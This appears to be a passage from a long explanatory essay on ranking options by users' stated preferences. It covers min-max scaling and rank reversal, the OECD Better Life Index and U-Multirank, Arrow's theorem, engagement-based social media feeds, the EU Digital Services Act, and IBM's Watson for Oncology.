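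For most searches, a fully random order doesn't help users find the option that suits them. If one hotel out of thirty suits a traveller best, a random order puts it among the first five only one time in six. A random order of the three laptops would list C above B half the time, although B dominates C. Neither A nor B is better on both price and battery life, but a random order would still be wrong half the time for any buyer who has a trade-off rate between the two. It would be better to ask that buyer whether three more hours of battery are worth 300 euros.

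A site could instead follow the stated criteria and settle the rest at random. For a buyer who has mentioned only price and battery life, this rules out any order with C above B and leaves three: A-B-C, B-A-C and B-C-A. If the site picks one of these orders at random, A comes first one time in three. If it picks the first laptop at random from those that no other laptop dominates, A comes first one time in two. A shop could sensibly prefer the second method because it treats the makers of A and B equally at the top of the list, but the buyer never asked for equal treatment of makers.

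## Rankings that let users set the weights: the Better Life Index and U-Multirank

A site that does not want to order hard pairs at random can ask users how much each criterion matters to them. Two public projects of the 2010s tried this. The Better Life Index, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compares countries by quality of life. U-Multirank, which had European Union funding, compared universities. The index uses a user's answers to calculate one score for each country, but U-Multirank's makers thought nobody could justify such a score.

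### What users of the Better Life Index decide

When the OECD launched the Better Life Index in 2011, it told users "YOU decide for yourself" what makes for a better life. The OECD's *Well-being Data Monitor* explains how the current version, which dates from 2025, works. A user rates eleven topics from 0 to 10, each starting at 5, and the site divides each rating by the sum of all eleven to get that topic's weight. If a user raises knowledge and skills to 10 and leaves the rest alone, that topic's weight becomes 10/60, or 16.7 per cent, and each other topic's becomes 8.3 per cent.

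A country's total is then the weighted sum of its scores on the topics:

V = w1v1 + w2v2 + … + w11v11

Because the underlying figures come in dollars, years and percentages, the OECD first converts each one to a number between 0 and 1 by min-max scaling:

v = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The Better Life Index gives the country with the lowest value on an indicator 0 and the country with the highest value 1. For something bad, such as homicide, it subtracts the result from 1, so the country with the lowest rate gets 1.

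Users control only the topic weights. The OECD chose the 24 indicators, one to three for each topic, and gives the indicators within a topic equal weight. The score for work and job quality, for example, is the average of the employment rate, the gender wage gap and long working hours, so a user who cares about long hours but not the wage gap cannot weight them differently. The OECD also estimated about 8 per cent of the data, where countries had no figure.

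The OECD also chose to add scores, which lets a country make up for bad housing with good schools. *What matters the most to people?* (Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto, 2018) explains that a geometric mean, which multiplies scores, would have limited this. The OECD kept the ordinary average because it is easier to understand and gave a very similar ranking, and because with a geometric mean a single zero would have reduced a whole topic's score to zero.

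The Better Life Index has no slider for some values. *Towards a Distribution-Sensitive Better Life Index* points out that the index uses only national figures. Suppose illness, poverty and unemployment fall on the same people in one country and on different people in another. If the national figures match, the two countries get the same score, however much the user cares about the difference.

### How much the weights matter

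In *OECD's "Better life index"*, Kasparian and Rolland (2012) tested the slogan on the 34 countries of the 2011 edition by drawing more than 430 million random sets of weights. Canada came first in 47 per cent of them, Australia in 39 per cent and Sweden in 10 per cent. Another thirteen countries could come first, but only with very unusual weights. In a separate run of 100,000 draws, 262 of the 528 pairs of countries they compared kept the same order every time. More extreme weights might still reverse some of those pairs, since random draws seldom put nearly all the weight on one topic.

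Kasparian and Rolland conclude that the index contains a hierarchy that the user's weights hardly affect. This is a fair criticism of the slogan but not necessarily of the index, because if one country does better than another on almost every topic, most users should get the same order. The weights still determine whether Canada or Australia ranks higher.

The sliders on the 2011 site also accepted only whole numbers from 0 to 5, which reduced the number of countries that could come first from sixteen to ten. Japan could come first with finer weights, but could rank no higher than twelfth with whole numbers.

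A topic's influence on the ranking can also differ from the weight the user gave it. A country is rarely the best or the worst on several indicators at once, so countries' average scores on a topic with three indicators seldom span the full range from 0 to 1. Kasparian and Rolland note that such a topic separates countries less than a topic with one indicator, even when the user rates the two equally.

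### How an unwanted laptop reverses the order

Min-max scaling has a more serious problem, which two of the laptops are enough to show. Laptop A costs 600 euros and runs for 8 hours, while laptop B costs 900 euros and runs for 11. A buyer gives price a weight of 60 per cent and battery life 40 per cent. With only these two listed, A is the best on price and the worst on battery life, so it scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. B scores 0.4, so A ranks first.

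The shop now adds C, which costs 1,500 euros and runs for 11 hours. B dominates C, but because C is now the most expensive machine, B's price score rises from 0 to (1,500 − 900) / (1,500 − 600), or about 0.67.

| Laptop | Price score | Battery score | Total with C on the list | Total without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | – |

B now beats A, although neither laptop has changed and the buyer's weights are still 60 and 40. Decision theorists call this rank reversal.

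It happens because how much each euro counts under a 60 per cent weight depends on the range of prices on the list. On the first list, prices span 300 euros and battery life spans three hours. With 60 per cent of the score for price and 40 per cent for battery life, an extra hour counts for as much as a saving of 67 euros. On the second list, prices span 900 euros, and the same weights make an extra hour worth 200 euros. B costs 100 euros for each extra hour, which is more than an hour is worth on the first list but less than it is worth on the second.

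With these weights, adding any 11-hour laptop that costs more than 1,050 euros puts B ahead of A. A shop that earns more on B could therefore push it to the top by stocking an overpriced machine that nobody buys, while still applying the buyer's own weights and the same formula to every product. The bias would come from the choice of which laptops to rank, where few people would look for it.

Kasparian and Rolland show that the Better Life Index can go wrong in the same way, using an example with four invented countries and two equally weighted topics. Country C starts ahead of country B, by 5.25 points to 4.75 on a scale of 10. When the best country doubles its result on one topic and the worst country improves on the other, B moves ahead of C, by 3.19 to 3.06, although neither B's nor C's results have changed. Scaling can also magnify small gaps. In the 2011 data, Mexico scored 0 for time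 devoted to leisure and personal care, although it was only about two hours a week behind the best countries.

### Asking what an hour is worth

The remedy is to ask the buyer for a trade-off rate instead of a percentage. If r is the number of euros that an extra hour of battery is worth to the buyer, the site can score each laptop by

V = r × hours − price

If an extra hour is worth 80 euros, A scores 40 and B scores −20. At 120 euros, A scores 360 and B scores 420. B beats A exactly when an extra hour is worth more than 100 euros, and adding or removing C doesn't change this.

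The site can still use percentages if it ties them to specific differences. *Multi-criteria analysis*, the British government manual, recommends swing weighting, in which people compare the move from worst to best on one criterion with the same move on another. A buyer who values an hour at 67 euros would give weights of 60 and 40 when the moves are 300 euros and three hours. Adding C to the list widens the price move to 900 euros, so the same buyer's weights must change to about 82 and 18, which keeps A first.

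Multiplying instead of adding also prevents this reversal, because the site then ranks by percentage differences. With weights of 60 for price and 40 for battery life, a price 1 per cent higher cancels out a battery life 1.5 per cent longer. B costs 50 per cent more than A and runs 37.5 per cent longer, so A ranks above B whatever else is for sale. But the site has replaced one assumption with another, because the buyer never said that they think about price and battery life in percentages.

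The trade-off rate also rests on assumptions, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a standard work on choices with several criteria. The formula above assumes a steady rate, so an hour is worth the same however many hours and euros the buyer already has. This is often false. Someone who works ten-hour days away from a socket might pay a lot to go from eight hours to ten, and almost nothing to go from ten to eleven.

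A site can deal with that by replacing the straight line with a curve for each criterion and adding up the results. Keeney and Raiffa show that, with three or more criteria, such a sum represents a person's preferences only if the way the person trades some criteria against each other does not depend on the levels of the rest. This condition can hold even if the criteria are correlated among the products in the shop.

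Weight in kilograms could easily break this condition. A buyer might pay 150 euros for an extra hour of battery life in a light laptop to carry every day, but only 20 euros in a heavy one that will stay on a desk beside a socket. Neither a single rate between price and battery life nor a sum of curves can describe this buyer's preferences. The site would have to ask about light and heavy laptops separately.

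### Universities without a total score

U-Multirank avoided the problem of weights by not combining its criteria. *User-driven HE ranking U-Multirank launches* (Smith, 2014) reports that it opened with 850 universities and 30 criteria, covering teaching, research, international orientation, links with business and regional involvement. U-Multirank graded each university from A (very good) to E (weak) on each criterion. More than 95 per cent of the universities had at least one A, and only 12 per cent had more than ten.

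U-Multirank's makers argued that no theory or evidence justified a composite score, and that small changes in the weights moved universities a long way up or down existing league tables. Their claim about weights can be true alongside Kasparian and Rolland's seemingly conflicting finding for countries, because the data differ. League tables separate many universities by tiny margins, and a university strong in research may be weak in regional work, whereas in the OECD's data many countries were ahead of others under almost any weights.

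U-Multirank users chose a type of university and then the indicators they cared about. They could sort the list alphabetically, by a single indicator, or like an Olympic medal table, by the number of As, with ties broken by the number of Bs, and so on.

The medal table applies extreme weights, though it appears to have none. A university with one A and nine Es ranks above a university with ten Bs, because no number of Bs can make up for having fewer As. All the chosen indicators also count equally, so a user who selects four research indicators and one for teaching has, perhaps without meaning to, given research four times the weight of teaching.

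The letter grades depended on which universities took part. For most indicators, U-Multirank's *Rank Group Calculation* (2018) gives an A to results more than 25 per cent above the median (the middle value in the sample), a B to other results above the median, and a C to results up to 25 per cent below it. If the median is 60, an A requires a result above 75.

Rank reversal can therefore happen here too. Suppose a student picks two indicators, both with a median of 60. University P scores 74 and 50, earning a B and a C. University Q scores 62 on both, earning two Bs, so it ranks first. If weaker universities then join and lower the first indicator's median to 58, the threshold for an A falls to 72.5. P now has an A and a C, which puts it ahead of Q, which still has two Bs.

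Missing data also limited the user's choice. Ireland's Higher Education Authority warns in its *U-Multirank Dashboard* that universities reported the data themselves, and that the charts stay blank where a university supplied none.

U-Multirank ran from 2013 to 2023, according to CHE, a German centre for higher education that helps develop its successor. It then became part of the European Higher Education Sector Observatory (EHESO), an EU data service. EHESO's *Benchmarking Tool for Higher Education Institutions* describes a redesigned comparison tool that opened in December 2025, covers 3,500 institutions and keeps most of U-Multirank's structure. In the simple view, the user picks one institution and an algorithm picks the peers. EURASHE's *The EHESO Benchmarking Tool* reports that the algorithm selects the 15 institutions most similar on a small set of structural indicators. Users who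 want to choose the peers have to open the expert view.

The Study in Europe Radar, a separate tool for students, opened in October 2026. EHESO's *European Student Hub* presents it as a way to compare institutions by individual preferences and priorities. More than 50 students, student representatives and policy experts attended an online workshop during the planning. EHESO's *Students help shape the future of the European Student Hub* (2025) reports that participants named housing, the cost of living and financial requirements as their main concerns, often ahead of academic indicators. U-Multirank's five areas covered none of these concerns, so students could choose freely among its indicators and still not find the ones that mattered most. EHESO plans to add information about countries and cities in a second phase. Gaps in the data also remain because EHESO can get more than 30 per cent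 of its more thematic indicators only from the institutions themselves.

### Letting the criteria vote

Another way to avoid trade-off rates would be to rank one option above another if it wins on most criteria. In a 1954 paper, the mathematician Kenneth May described what can happen under this rule. He asked 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The first was the most intelligent, the second the best looking and the third the richest.

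| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Best | Worst | Middle |
| Second | Middle | Best | Worst |
| Third | Worst | Middle | Best |

The first partner beats the second on intelligence and wealth, the second beats the third on intelligence and looks, and the third beats the first on looks and wealth. Preferring whichever partner wins on two of the three criteria therefore produces a cycle, so it can't rank them. Seventeen of the students made choices that formed this cycle.

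The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1951 that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. Take any rule that turns the rankings of several voters into one complete ranking of three or more options, without circles, whatever the voters' rankings happen to be. Arrow asked for three further conditions:

- If every voter prefers X to Y, the rule puts X above Y.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the voters rank those two, and not on any third option.
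- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

No rule satisfies all of the conditions. If criteria take the place of voters, a ranker who knows only how each criterion orders the options must give up at least one condition.

A ranker may not lose much by what it gives up. A buyer may want one criterion always to prevail, even though a voter who always prevailed would be a dictator. Europe's rules for airline displays let a travel agent sort by fare alone, and someone who needs the cheapest ticket has no reason to object. A ranker can also give up completeness, by listing B above C and leaving A unplaced.

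The theorem also doesn't rule out weighted sums, because price and battery life have amounts as well as orders. But the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds if the rule uses the distances on each scale while treating every scale's unit and zero point as arbitrary, with nothing to connect one scale to another. Min-max scaling treats them this way. A min-max ranking with weights of 60 and 40 is complete, has no circles, respects unanimity and lets neither criterion always prevail, so it must break the condition about third options, as it did when laptop C was added. A rate in euros per hour connects the scales and removes the conflict. Ranking by the user's criteria is therefore possible despite Arrow's theorem, which is a reason to ask the user for a rate.

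### The weights people give

By the end of 2017 the Better Life Index had received more than eight million visits, and about 130,000 users had shared their weights with the OECD. Balestra and colleagues found that health got the most weight, followed by life satisfaction, education and work-life balance. Civic engagement got the least. Men gave more weight to income than women did, and older users gave more to health, safety and the environment.

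These users do not represent the public. Only 41 per cent were women, 57 per cent were between 15 and 34, and the OECD could not tell whether the same person had answered twice. The weights also varied much more between individuals than between groups. A model that used sex, age, region and conditions in the user's country explained only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in any topic's weight. A ranker that guessed a person's weights from these facts would do little better than one that gave everyone the average weights.

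It is unclear how well the ratings capture what users would give up. Balestra and colleagues point out that the site never makes users face a trade-off, and that some may not realise that raising one topic lowers the share of all the others. Someone who rates health 5 out of 5 and every other topic 4 may consider health far more important, but gives it only 11.1 per cent of the total weight, compared with 9.1 per cent under equal weights. Users also rate topics in general, not particular gains in income or safety. People who were more satisfied with their health, jobs or communities tended to give those topics more weight, which may be because they had pursued what they valued or had come to value what they had.

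Experiments give further reasons for caution about stated weights. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in 1993 that people adjust their weights too little when the range of a criterion changes. A buyer may call price "60 per cent important" whether the laptops differ by 300 or 900 euros, which is the mistake that lets C reverse the order of A and B. In 1988, Weber and other colleagues had shown that a criterion gets more total weight when researchers split it into parts. Whoever draws up the list of topics therefore influences the weights users choose. In 2001, Mari Pöyhönen and Raimo Hämäläinen compared five methods of asking people for weights and traced much of the disagreement between the methods to people's habit of answering with a few familiar numbers.

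Answers to trade-off questions also depend on how the question is asked. In 1988 Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic reported an experiment about two road safety programmes. One would hold deaths to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and the other to 570 at $12 million. When people were asked to choose between them, 67 per cent took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. Their answers implied a preference for the cheaper programme in 96 per cent of cases.

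The first programme costs $43 million more and saves 70 more lives, or about $614,000 for each extra life. Most people valued a life at more than that when they chose between the programmes, but almost everyone valued it at less when they filled in a number. This is probably because people who have to choose look for a reason and settle on the most important criterion, while people who have to supply a number think about both amounts.

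A laptop site would face the same difficulty. Asking the buyer to choose between laptops A and B may produce a higher value for battery life than asking how much an extra hour is worth, or a lower one if the buyer thinks about price first. The buyer may not have had a settled value for battery life before being asked, in which case the site's method helps create one. Decision analysts usually ask in more than one way and raise any contradictions with the person. This cannot guarantee a true answer, but it prevents the ranker from quietly picking the method whose answers it prefers.

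People's answers are not arbitrary, though. Balestra and colleagues review studies in which people ranked imaginary lives, chose between pairs of outcomes or divided 100 million euros among public goals, and health usually ranked at or near the top. Broad priorities appear to vary much less between methods than exact rates do, and they are often enough to rank options. The order of A and B depends only on whether the buyer's rate is above or below 100 euros an hour, so a buyer who hesitates between 40 and 70 has already given a usable answer.

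### When stated criteria fix an order

A user's stated preferences determine the order of two options exactly when every trade-off between the criteria consistent with those preferences puts the same option first. They determine a whole list when this is true of every pair. With three laptops and a constant rate of trade-off between the criteria, there are three possible lists.

| Value of an extra hour | Order |
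|---|---|
| Less than 100 euros | A, B, C |
| Between 100 and 300 euros | B, A, C |
| More than 300 euros | B, C, A |

A buyer who mentions only price and battery life, without giving a rate in euros per hour, fits all three rows. So does a buyer who says "60 per cent price, 40 per cent battery", because those weights are compatible with any rate until someone attaches them to a range of prices and hours. Even a rough rate, such as between 120 and 250 euros for an hour, is enough to settle the entire list.

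If the buyer also cares about the screen, the site needs a second rate. When rates are constant, a full set of trade-offs requires one fewer rate than there are criteria, so the Better Life Index would need ten for its topics or 23 for its indicators. Few people would answer that many questions. But a user who wants one recommendation can answer far fewer, because only the top option has to be the same in every ranking that fits the user's answers. If a buyer says that an hour is worth at least 120 euros, B ranks first, and the buyer doesn't have to decide whether A or C comes second.

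## Social media feeds: engagement, date order and what users say they want

People who open TikTok, Instagram or X (Twitter until July 2023) usually state no criteria for ranking posts, unlike visitors to the Better Life Index, who move a few sliders before they see a ranking. The company still has to order a large number of posts for each user, and it mostly does so by predicting how that user will react to them.

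### How a feed scores a post

In April 2023 Twitter's program predicted ten reactions to a post, including whether the user would repost it, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, add that TikTok's program, according to reports from 2021, predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. A program of this kind typically combines its predictions in a weighted sum:

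score = w1p1 + w2p2 + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction (or, for viewing time, a number of seconds). This is usually called engagement ranking.

The weights a feed gives to predicted actions can matter as much as the predictions. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) cites code Twitter published in 2023, in which a predicted reply counted for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

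| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts as 1 like | Score if a reply counts as 27 likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 10% | 0.5% | 0.105 | 0.235 |
| A jibe about a politician | 2% | 2% | 0.04 | 0.56 |

The feed ranks the jibe above the photo once it counts a reply as worth more than about five likes. No user has said how many likes a reply is worth, and most would find the question odd. Companies instead test different versions of the ranking and look for the ones that bring people back.

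Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do, from stated preferences, which are what people say they want. Engagement ranking relies on revealed preferences. There is good reason to trust behaviour more, since people may say what they think they ought to want and then do something else. But a company that treats its engagement score as a measure of what is good for users assumes both that people react to what they want and that getting it is good for them. Someone who writes a furious reply to a post may not want to see more like it, and someone recovering from an eating disorder may want to watch every weight-loss video to the end and be worse off for it.

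Companies know about the problem and ask users questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already use predicted survey answers in their rankings, and that doing so can improve retention. But companies collect far more clicks than survey answers, so rankings still depend mostly on engagement.

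### The audit of Twitter

A feed may be full of angry posts because the user follows angry people, because the user likes angry posts, or because the ranking promotes posts that the user reacts to by reflex but would rather not see. Milli and colleagues designed their study to separate these explanations. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter chose for them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from, and answered questions about every one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

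Tweets in the engagement order expressed more anger than those in date order, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings normally vary), and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17. Readers reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness with the engagement order. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make people happier and less angry, on the theory that companies keep whatever brings users back.

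Overall, users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the date-ordered ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the date-ordered ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's ranking therefore failed to give people what they wanted mainly on politics, where people react most strongly to things they would rather not see.

The researchers then built a third order from the users' own answers. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", kept the ten highest-scoring of the twenty or so available, and broke ties at random. The tweets in this order were less angry and less hostile than those in Twitter's, almost entirely because it removed tweets by the reader's political opponents, including their attacks on the reader's side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in Twitter's order, and both orders left readers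 with much the same opinion of their opponents.

This is the trouble Fisher and colleagues foresaw with AI models that reflect each user's outlook, but it may not be inevitable. Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of the small pool, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues also found that ranking by stated preference showed people less of their own racial or religious group, the opposite pattern. Perhaps, on reflection, people stand by their political loyalties more than their racial or religious ones.

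Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favor of tweets that didn't express hostility, instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. In Phillips-Brown's terms, the tie-breaking rule uses an external value to supplement what users said, never to override it. But that value can affect much of the ranking, because a scale with three answers produces many ties, and a user who said yes to two tweets may have wanted one of them much more.

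### Replying to what one dislikes

Epstein and colleagues studied why the posts users engage with don't match the values they say they hold. In autumn 2024, they asked 715 American users of X about their personal values, using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19, which includes tradition, caring and pleasure. A language model then labelled the values expressed in the posts each user could have seen.

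Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30 between a user's values and those in the posts. The posts that X's algorithm promoted from those same accounts tended to conflict with the user's values, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the promoted posts slightly matched Republicans' values.

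Likes and reposts also matched people's values. Replies hardly did, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, probably because people often reply in order to argue. If X gives replies a heavy weight, it will show people more posts they want to argue with, which will lead to more such replies. The evidence for this loop is thin, because the analysis of users' own reactions covers only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and replies were only about 7 per cent of engagement. Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs a causal test. If they are right about it, X could close part of the gap without surveying users, by giving replies less weight.

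### Experiments with reordered feeds

None of this establishes that the order of a feed changes what people believe. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large test, which took place during the 2020 American election. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to switch some users of both platforms to date order. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less abuse. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

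Many people took this as a sign that feed algorithms have little political effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation, that switching an algorithm off does not undo what it has already done. In summer 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic feed or date order, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Because 24 per cent had already been using date order, the researchers could study the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

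Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching it off had no comparable effect. People who tried the algorithm had begun to follow more conservative activists, and they would still see those accounts' posts after switching back to date order. Their date-ordered feeds contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had used date order throughout.

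The first result comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen to leave X's default setting, and they may respond to an algorithm differently from other users. It also concerns X as it was in 2023. Still, it explains why the Meta experiment could find no effect even if the algorithm had mattered earlier.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the algorithmic feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days, moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. This changed how warmly users felt toward the opposing party by about two degrees on a 100-degree scale.

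*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. A control group kept the platforms' own order, and the others each received one of five alternatives. One promoted posts that a classifier rated as curious, compassionate or well reasoned, and another also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that the average Republican and the average Democrat were both likely to find valuable.

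Together, the five alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees. That is small, but the gap has grown by only about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute a day, while time on X rose by about a third of a minute, so a calmer order doesn't necessarily drive users away.

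Participants also reported slightly fewer positive experiences on the platforms. They had not asked for these rankings, which reflected values chosen by the researchers. Less hatred between parties may well be worth a slightly less pleasant feed, because it benefits people other than the reader. But a platform that adopted such a ranking for that reason could not say it was only giving users what they wanted.

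### Is date order neutral?

Researchers use date order as their baseline, much as Greminger used random order for hotels, and critics of engagement ranking often want platforms to return to it. Date order requires no weights or guesses about the user, and anyone can check whether a platform has followed it.

Date order is neutral between posts, but it favours people who post a lot. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts, of which 99 post once a day and one posts 50 times. That one account supplies 50 of the day's 149 posts, or about a third, and so around seven of the latest twenty. Apollo's displays favoured airlines with many departures for a similar reason. Anyone can gain from date order by posting more often.

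A platform could show only the latest post from each account, which would treat accounts equally but hide most of what a busy news agency publishes. Somebody has to decide what counts as one unit, as when choosing between a lottery among candidates and one between parties.

The choice of baseline also affects what researchers mean when they say an algorithm demotes something. Gauthier and colleagues recorded where the posts in each kind of feed came from.

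| Source of posts | Date order | X's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| News organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Researchers have concluded that X's algorithm demotes news organisations, which is true compared with date order. But news organisations tend to post many times a day, which is probably one reason they fill a quarter of a date-ordered feed. Compared with a feed that showed one post per account, the algorithm might demote them less or not at all.

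An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, compared three feeds (Northwestern University, 2026). One ranked posts by engagement, one showed them in date order, and one ranked frequent posters ("super-posters") lower, while making toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* reports that engagement ranking increased toxic content and made users think the country was more polarised, while the third feed reduced divisive content and increased enjoyment. Because the third feed changed several things at once, it is unclear how much of the benefit came from ranking super-posters lower.

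Date order also depends on whom people follow, and on X the algorithm had influenced those choices. Still, a list of followed accounts is the closest most users come to stating a criterion. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, the list matched people's values much better than the algorithm's selection did.

### Feeds with sliders for values

Users could also say directly what they want more of. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a feed for X with a slider for each of Schwartz's 19 values, running from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more). A language model rates how strongly a post supports each value, from 0 to 6, and the post's score is the sum of these ratings, each multiplied by the user's slider setting for that value.

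Suppose a user sets caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5, and leaves the rest at 0. A post about a charity auction that rates 5 for caring and 2 for wealth scores 5 − 1 = 4. A post showing off a new car that rates 0 for caring and 6 for wealth scores 0 − 3 = −3. Each post's score does not depend on the other posts, so adding a third post cannot reverse the order of these two. Under min-max scaling, adding laptop C did reverse the order of the other two laptops.

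The researchers tested whether people could recognise the result. In the first experiment, 141 users saw posts from their own X feeds in two orders side by side, one ranked by a value they held strongly and the other by X. They identified the value-based feed 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. In the second, 250 users set the sliders themselves. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 72.6 per cent of the time, and those who changed more did so 61.5 per cent of the time. A feed that reflects more of what users say they want is therefore harder for them to check. Some participants with all 19 sliders complained of too many options, and some with only a few wanted more.

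People may recognise a feed without preferring it, so these experiments do not establish that they would be happier with the sliders or keep using them. The new order did differ greatly from X's ranking, with an average agreement of 0.06 on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

X's ranking still had some influence, because the candidate posts came from its algorithmic feed and posts with equal scores stayed in X's order. Ties may be common, since posts that attack a value and posts unrelated to it both score 0. Someone who turns up the tolerance slider will see more tolerant posts, but the slider cannot move intolerant posts below unrelated ones.

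Epstein, who also worked on this system, said in Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) that feeds built on stated values could end up doing little more than echoing personal tastes. But the 47 people who were free to move every slider boosted posts about other people's welfare and the natural world much more than posts about success, power and wealth, so their feeds were not especially selfish.

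### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 gives users more modest control. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, the programs that choose and order what people see, and any options for changing those parameters. Platforms must give the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, but they don't have to give numerical weights. A platform that offers several orders must let users switch between them at any time through a control that is easy to reach.

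Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, which means automated use of personal data to assess things such as someone's interests or behaviour. A feed in date order would qualify. A list of the most popular posts in the country would too, although it would still be ranked by engagement, based on everyone's clicks instead of one person's. The article does not require companies to follow the preferences users state.

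The first court ruling on these rules came from a private lawsuit that Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, brought against Meta shortly before the Dutch election of October 2025. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but it was hard to find, and the apps returned to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened them or moved to another section. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the Amsterdam District Court found breaches of Articles 27 and 38 and ordered Meta to preserve a user's choice. The judges did not accept that users who move between sections of an app are asking to return to the profiled feed, which is a sensible limit on what a company may infer from behaviour.

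Meta changed the apps for Dutch users in January 2026. It lost an appeal in March, after dropping all but its procedural objections, and then took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. Meta argued that the matter belonged to the European Commission and other European regulators, but by July the Commission had not officially interpreted the requirement for an accessible choice. In March, EDRi (2026), an association of digital rights groups, filed a complaint that YouTube makes its option without profiling counter-intuitive and hard to reach. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, accuses the Commission of leaving Article 38 "effectively dormant".

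The Commission has relied instead on Articles 34 and 35, which require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It issued preliminary findings against TikTok over addictive design in February 2026. It issued similar findings against Facebook and Instagram in July (Chapman, 2026, *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*). In November it provisionally found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of "rabbit holes". *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes these as runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok disputes the finding, which could lead to a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

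The Commission objects partly to the way engagement ranking infers what users want from what they watch. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), it criticises TikTok's system for treating repeated watching of potentially triggering videos as "positive signs of interest". The objection would still apply if a viewer sincerely asked for more, because the Commission is also judging that some content is bad for people in large doses, whatever they want. That judgment is easy to defend for a fourteen-year-old watching videos about weight loss, but harder to defend for an adult who likes sad songs.

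An option without profiling protects only the people who choose it, and Fabbri asks whether many will. When Gauthier and colleagues recruited their participants in 2023, X offered date order in a tab beside the main feed, and 76 per cent of the participants were using the default algorithmic feed. Staying with the default is a revealed preference, and it may be no better than a click as a guide to what they would have said they wanted.

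## Ranking cancer treatments for a patient

In the 2010s IBM sold hospitals a program called Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments for individual cancer patients. It extracted details such as age, type of cancer and test results from the medical record, and the doctor checked them. It then sorted the possible treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). Oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it, and it drew on more than 300 journals and 200 textbooks. For each treatment, doctors could open the supporting studies and a list of side effects.

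In 2019 Rosalind McDougall, an ethicist at the University of Melbourne, argued that Watson ranked treatments to maximise lifespan, a goal that many patients do not share. One patient with a terminal illness may want more chemotherapy, while another may want only relief from symptoms. Watson gave both the same list if their medical details matched. McDougall also feared that doctors and patients would treat the list as the right answer and not notice the value judgement in it.

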